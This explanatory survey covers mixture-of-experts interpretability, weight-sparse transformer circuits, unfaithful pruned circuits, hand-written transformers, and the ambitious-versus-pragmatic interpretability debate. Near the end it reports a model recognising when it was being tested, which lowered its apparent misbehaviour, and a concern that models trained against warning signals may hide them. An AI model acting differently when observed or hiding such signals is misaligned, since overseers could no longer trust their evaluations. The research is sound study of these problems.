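The experts' output to the stream may be harder to interpret than the neurons inside them. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each of the numbers that a feed-forward part adds to the stream, and scored how specific the descriptions were. A standard mixture-of-experts model scored 0.268 and a dense one 0.375. All the selected experts add to the same numbers, so the sum can be hard to interpret even when the neurons inside each expert are easy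 to interpret.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each one, they gave a language model the 20 texts on which the expert's weighted output was largest, along with the words that output promoted, and had it write one sentence about the expert's role. One late expert in OLMoE is active inside LaTeX formatting and promotes closing braces, and an early one completes chemical names such as "glutamine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces and counties of Iran. They conclude that experts perform narrow linguistic or semantic tasks and are neither subject specialists nor simple token detectors. Most labels scored above 0.8 on their version of the detection test.

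To check whether the experts affect the output as their labels suggest, the researchers wrote prompts for 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts on each token and the rest contribute nothing, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out in 80 per cent of cases, which is also weak evidence, since random selection would leave it out 87.5 per cent of the time. How often the expert ranked first is better evidence, although the ranking relies on an estimate of each expert's direct contribution rather than on the effect of removing the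 expert.

Herbst and colleagues also compare the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger when they sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 small groups than when they used 10 broad ones. They take this as a sign that the experts have narrow tasks. But merging groups can only reduce this kind of difference, so finer groups will generally show a larger difference. Their random baseline corrects for small samples but not for this effect.

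### Do the two papers conflict?

The scores of 0.49 for one method and over 0.8 for the other come from different tests, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Herbst and colleagues used 10 texts with the expert active and 10 without, so flagging every text would already score 0.67. A reader with RouterInterp's recall of 0.64 and the same rate of false alarms would score about 0.54 on Lasy and colleagues' mix of texts and 0.72 on the even mix. Herbst and colleagues' scorer also accepted looser matches, and they took their positive examples from the texts on which the expert's output was largest, much as Friedman and colleagues did when testing rules for attention features.

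When Lasy and colleagues ran Herbst and colleagues' labelling method on their own test, it scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE. For 19 per cent of the OLMoE experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. The labels thus describe what an expert does when its output is largest, but cover much less of what it does otherwise.

The findings about neurons are compatible with superposed specialisation, because an expert can have one clean neuron for injuries and another for diodes, and the router can still send it both kinds of text. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on toy models, which measured how cleanly an expert's weights represent its features, not how the router chooses experts.

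The papers disagree about whether a whole expert has one job. Herbst and colleagues treat each expert as a module whose role can be described in one sentence, though they do not claim that experts are entirely free of superposition. The two views could be reconciled if an expert applies a single operation to inputs that look unrelated. For example, an expert that closes brackets would receive tokens from mathematics, code and legal citations. Lasy and colleagues would count these as several kinds of input, while Herbst and colleagues would count closing brackets as one task. Lasy and colleagues consider this explanation possible and leave it for future work, but it is hard to see what single operation an expert would apply to both bruises and diodes.

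Lasy and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the narrower question of predicting the router, because their test covers ordinary selections as well as the most extreme ones. Earlier researchers found experts that favour a particular language, and small sets of experts that switch a model's refusals on and off. These results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that most of the apparent modularity in Command A+, a model with 128 experts per layer, disappeared in a preregistered causal test. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) still treats the dispute over domain specialisation as open and turns to neurons within and across experts.

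Sequences of experts may be easier to interpret than single experts. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, recorded the top-scoring expert for each of about 10 million tokens at nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with the same sequence of experts, or path, tended to have related meanings, even across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained the brands Adidas, McDonald's and Lenovo (the last in Chinese). There are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, so tokens that share one can be expected to be somewhat related. A path also describes nine layers together and doesn't explain what any one of them computes.

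### What a perfect account of the router would leave out

Someone who could predict every routing decision from a readable description would know which four experts run on a token, but not what each expert's roughly 25 million weights do to it.

Ye and colleagues show how much of the experts' input does not affect the choice of expert. The router in gpt-oss-20b is a matrix with 32 rows, so it can respond to at most 32 independent directions and does not respond to at least 2,848 of the stream's 2,880 dimensions. The experts process all of them. Across the six models they studied, the part of the input that the router does not respond to held most of the information about a token's identity, language and position in the text, especially in the middle layers. Two tokens can therefore go to the same four experts and receive quite different additions to the stream.

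The account would also leave out attention. The router receives only one token's vector, but its choice depends on context. Ye and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon follows visibly different paths when it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in Python code. Attention must have brought the colon the information that distinguishes these uses, either in that layer or an earlier one. Lasy and colleagues read their features from the stream before the layer's attention step, so their descriptions cannot reflect what attention adds just before the router chooses. This may be why the descriptions fail to predict some of the router's decisions.

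A small change in one layer can also switch experts in the next. In the example with scores of 0.5 and 0.49, a shift of just over 0.01 replaces an expert that supplies a tenth of the output. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such switches in two models that use eight experts per layer. They forced the model to use a different expert at up to three layers, at the last token of a multiple-choice question. They then compared the change in the score gap between two answers with the change predicted from gradients and second derivatives.

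In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the prediction was wrong by 0.055 on average. When the researchers made the later layers keep their original experts, the error fell to 0.00025, even though the interventions still had 91 per cent of their usual effect. The corresponding errors in Gemma 4 were 0.12 and 0.0014. Nearly all the error therefore came from later layers switching experts. Xu and colleagues' own method, which estimates these switches, reduced the error by 60 to 63 per cent in Qwen and 22 to 47 per cent in Gemma, depending on the set of questions. In its current form, it takes more computation than running the altered model.

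Routing poses a serious difficulty for approximate accounts of a layer. In a dense model, a small error in one layer's output usually changes the next layer's output only slightly, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can cause the router to select a different expert that performs an unrelated computation.

### Attention, experts and router together

Nobody appears to have published an account that explains all three parts of a trained mixture-of-experts layer. Xu and colleagues study both experts and routers, but they predict the effects of interventions on a single pair of answers and do not explain attention. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes preliminary attribution graphs that run through the experts of several models. In these graphs, one or two experts carry most of the influence that passes through the routed part of a layer, and some experts seem to mix unrelated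 functions. Each graph describes a single prompt, so the graphs do not give a general rule for the layer's behavior.

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) defines circuits that include both attention heads and the neurons of experts, for a simplified transformer that uses one expert per token. It shows what form a joint account could take but does not describe a trained layer. Parameter decomposition could also cover all three parts in principle, since its developers say it suits any architecture. However, the language model they decomposed in full has no router.

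## Transformers trained or built to have short descriptions

All the accounts so far start from a network that is already trained, and a network trained only to perform well may have no short description. Turner and colleagues tried to delete an ordinary model's unneeded connections after training, but what remained was still longer than the original. Researchers can instead hold most connections at zero during training, or write the weights themselves.

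### Training with most weights at zero

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

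Such a layer takes few bits to describe. Most of the models have a stream of 2,048 numbers. With four times as many neurons, a layer would have about 50 million weights, of which 50,000 would be nonzero at the highest sparsity. Each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits to locate and 16 to state, so the layer takes about 1.4 million bits. That is a ninth of the 12.6 million bits for the much narrower example layer with d = 256. A fair comparison would use a dense layer that performs equally well, but Gao and colleagues compare models by the size of their circuits instead. They also give each model a dense table of which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to read, but with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens it has 4.2 million entries, roughly ten times the number of nonzero weights in eight such layers.

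To find the circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two completions, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. A node in a circuit is one neuron, one attention channel (a single entry of a query, key or value vector), or one point where a part of the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, an optimiser switches off as many nodes as it can while keeping the task loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right completion. Switching off a node means freezing it at its average activation over the training text.

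At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts text equally well. The circuits are sufficient for the tasks, as expected, because the optimiser selected them for sufficiency. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze only the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary too.

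### Closing a quotation mark

The published circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, so the model has to carry one yes-or-no fact, whether the opening mark was single, to the end of the string.

Two neurons in the first feed-forward part respond to the opening quotation mark. One, the detector, is positive for both single and double marks. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, and its query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the classifier's sign to the last position, where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative number favours a single one.

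Suppose the string opens with a single quote and the classifier's value there is −1. If the opening quote has an attention score of 5 and 20 other tokens have scores of 0, the softmax gives the quote e⁵/(e⁵ + 20) ≈ 88 per cent of the attention. If the other tokens' values are zero, the head outputs −0.88 and the model closes the string with a single quote.

Treating the query as constant is a simplification. Fixing it at one number over all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for about four fifths of the query's contribution. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A full description of even these four components would have to explain the other 32.

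Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The average falls as the context grows, from 0.1 for two open brackets among 20 tokens to 0.01 for two among 200. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list twice. Both predictions were right, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results support the explanation better than a low task loss would, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it. The explanation is still partial, since it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the team considered redundant,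 along with their 1,217 edges.

### Cost, scale and coverage

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers more than ten times as fast as they handle scattered ones. In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues have found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a special model a downside, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

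To connect sparse models with ordinary ones, the team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but the experiments don't explain how any dense layer works.

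Twenty tasks also cover very little of a layer. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a test of single weights on the full range of training text. A language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, and an automatic check tests the account on held-out text. Accounts passed for 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but about two thirds or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack an account that passes.

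*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that the zeros are trivially interpretable, so a large fraction of all the parameters have explanations. That is true, but this standard is easy to meet. If 99.9 per cent of the weights are zero, the fraction would be 99.9 per cent even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

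A circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task without describing what the model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and repeated the pruning on three language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, so the main result mostly held up. However, Drori also found several signs that the circuits were artifacts of the pruning.

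One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same words with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, in which the answer is "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning should not have found a small circuit for a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

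The circuit for the sensible version was also misleading. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so its head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. It still works because the value nodes it kept are active almost only on names. A researcher who read the circuit would not learn how the full model directs attention to the name. The necessity test would probably not reveal this, because the full model may well need the value nodes too, and the test doesn't check whether they do the same job there.

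Some nodes function differently in the pruned model than in the full model. In the pruned model for a punctuation task, one node distinguishes questions from statements. In the full model, that node's activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question.

The most worrying result is that a pruned circuit can match the full model on the prompts used for pruning but fail on new ones. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model could not have been relying on the second name in this way, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different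 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits relied on the second name and gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts.

Normalisation can help such circuits succeed. Suppose the stream has length 10 just before the output and a component of 1 in the direction of the right answer. Rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces that component to 0.1. If pruning leaves a stream of length 1 with a component of 0.5, rescaling leaves the component at 0.5. The output then receives five times as much evidence for the answer as in the full model, even though the circuit supplies half as much. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

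Drori's pruning set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones. But with averages, the simple choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. One reader replied that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments, but found the evidence that nodes changed their behaviour very clear. Another, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem there and attributed it to removed nodes whose effects cancel. This reader recommended the remedy used in that work, letting an adversary decide which unused nodes stay active.

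Gao and colleagues had already said that freezing nodes at their averages is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, and that their circuits do not fully meet the stricter standard. Drori's results are good evidence against treating a pruned circuit as a description of the model, unless the circuit passes further tests like the predictions about brackets. As Drori says, the results are not evidence against sparse training, because the problem is the pruning. The nonzero weights are still few enough to list, but someone has to explain how they work together in the full model.

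### Transformers written by hand or by program

If someone sets a network's weights to carry out a known program, the description exists before the network does. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts designed small logical networks this way in 1943. For transformers, the standard example is Tracr, which compiles programs into weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to attention and feed-forward operations. For example, an instruction to average a quantity over all positions can become a head that attends equally to every token.

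Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, have a language model write the weights directly in code, without a compiler or any training, then test and revise the result over 30 to 50 rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and all of them were correct on all 2,000 new examples. The smallest models with perfect scores on the examples used during revision had a median of 166 parameters. Transformers written by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also reached about 100 per cent accuracy, but the smallest perfect ones had a median of 100,000 parameters. So a layer written on purpose can also be much longer than it needs to be.

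The model for the greatest common divisor is simple enough to explain in full, apart from how it reads and writes digits. It starts with two numbers, A and B, and repeats one step:

(A, B) → (|A − B|, min(A, B))

Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, so the greatest common divisor never changes. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0). Further steps leave (6, 0) as it is, and the answer is 6.

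The model carries out each step with three ReLU units. One set of weights that would do this is

p = ReLU(A − B), q = ReLU(B − A), r = ReLU(B)

new A = p + q, new B = r − q

For 12 and 18, p is 0, q is 6 and r is 18, which gives 6 and 12 as required. The model repeats the block 1,000 times, exactly enough for numbers of up to three digits. The slowest pair, 999 and 1, loses 1 at each step and reaches (1, 0) at step 1,000. The description also predicts a failure that the test examples could not reveal. If the same blocks received 1,500 and 1, they would stop at (500, 1) and return 500 instead of 1.

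Mehta and colleagues tested whether short descriptions capture their models by having Opus 5.5 describe each model in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt the model from only the description and the task. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were perfectly accurate, but this shows little because Opus had already solved the same tasks without a description. Size is more informative, as the rebuilt models had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals (geometric mean), compared with 2,043 times for models built without the description. The descriptions therefore convey much of what makes the originals compact, although a rebuilt model could still use a different method internally.

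Models for language tasks are much harder to write by hand. The best model for judging whether a film review is positive matches 1,515 word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a word such as "not". The language models stayed near 190,000 parameters, and the method failed completely on one of the four language tasks. Mehta and colleagues say that current systems combine known methods rather than invent new ones, and that nobody has worked out how to program deep hierarchies of features without training.

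Researchers can test interpretation methods on written models because they already know the program. They can give a method only the weights, compare its account with the program, and count the steps it missed or wrongly added. Trials of causal scrubbing on artificial programs worked this way and found that some false hypotheses passed the test. With a trained network, researchers could not have been sure that those hypotheses were false.

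A method that fails on a written model is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but success is weaker evidence because written models can lack the main difficulties of a trained layer. A compiler can give each variable its own direction in the residual stream, which avoids superposition and interference weights. The programs are also already familiar, whereas trained networks often use approximate algorithms that nobody would write down, as ARC's 432-parameter network appears to.

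### Is full understanding the right goal?

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now argues that complete accounts should not be the field's main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and his team, recommends choosing a practical problem in AI safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and using the simplest method that works.

Their best example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, largely because the model had learned to recognise when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of how the model recognised tests, yet sparse autoencoders, despite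 years of work, did no better.

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replies that a fix nobody understands can stop working without warning. He compares such methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information with each print-out and can mislead. A proper debugger reveals wrong assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so knowing why a method works would help people judge whether it will still work on them.

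The Sonnet example partly supports him. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment. If so, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour that the subtraction seemed to reveal, though the team doubts that this happened. Without a full account of the layers involved, which would settle the question, researchers have to rely on judgement.

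The two sides also disagree about how to measure progress. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, but learned little from this about what the autoencoders were good for. They learned more from practical tests, which, for instance, mostly refuted their prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data. They want ambitious work to face such tests too. Gao answers that ambitious work already has good measures, such as replacing a feature's activations with those its explanation predicts and checking whether the model still works. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

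The bracket-counting circuit passes a test of understanding that the pragmatic team considers good, which is handcrafting inputs that fool the model. They would still object to the setting, because they think tiny models are so unlike the most capable ones that findings about them may not carry over. They also see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough to replace large ones. Gao concedes that sparse training can't scale to the largest models, but he hopes that a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would reveal recurring patterns that make the next model easier to understand. ARC's AlgZoo challenge starts with even smaller models, for similar reasons.

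A reader of Gao's post doubted that the goal is attainable at any scale, because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than one person can hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant part does not help, the reader argued, because a perfect answer about a network also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it overturns the answer. And if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than before, the ambitious approach starts to resemble the pragmatic one. Gao agrees that full understanding may be impossible, but pursues it because the benefit would be so large.

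The practical disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Nanda's team and the sceptical reader both want ambitious work to continue as one approach among several. Another reader argued against cutting it back too far. If developers train a model against a warning signal they only partly understand, the model may learn to hide the signal while the behaviour continues. Developers who knew what produced the behaviour could correct the cause instead.
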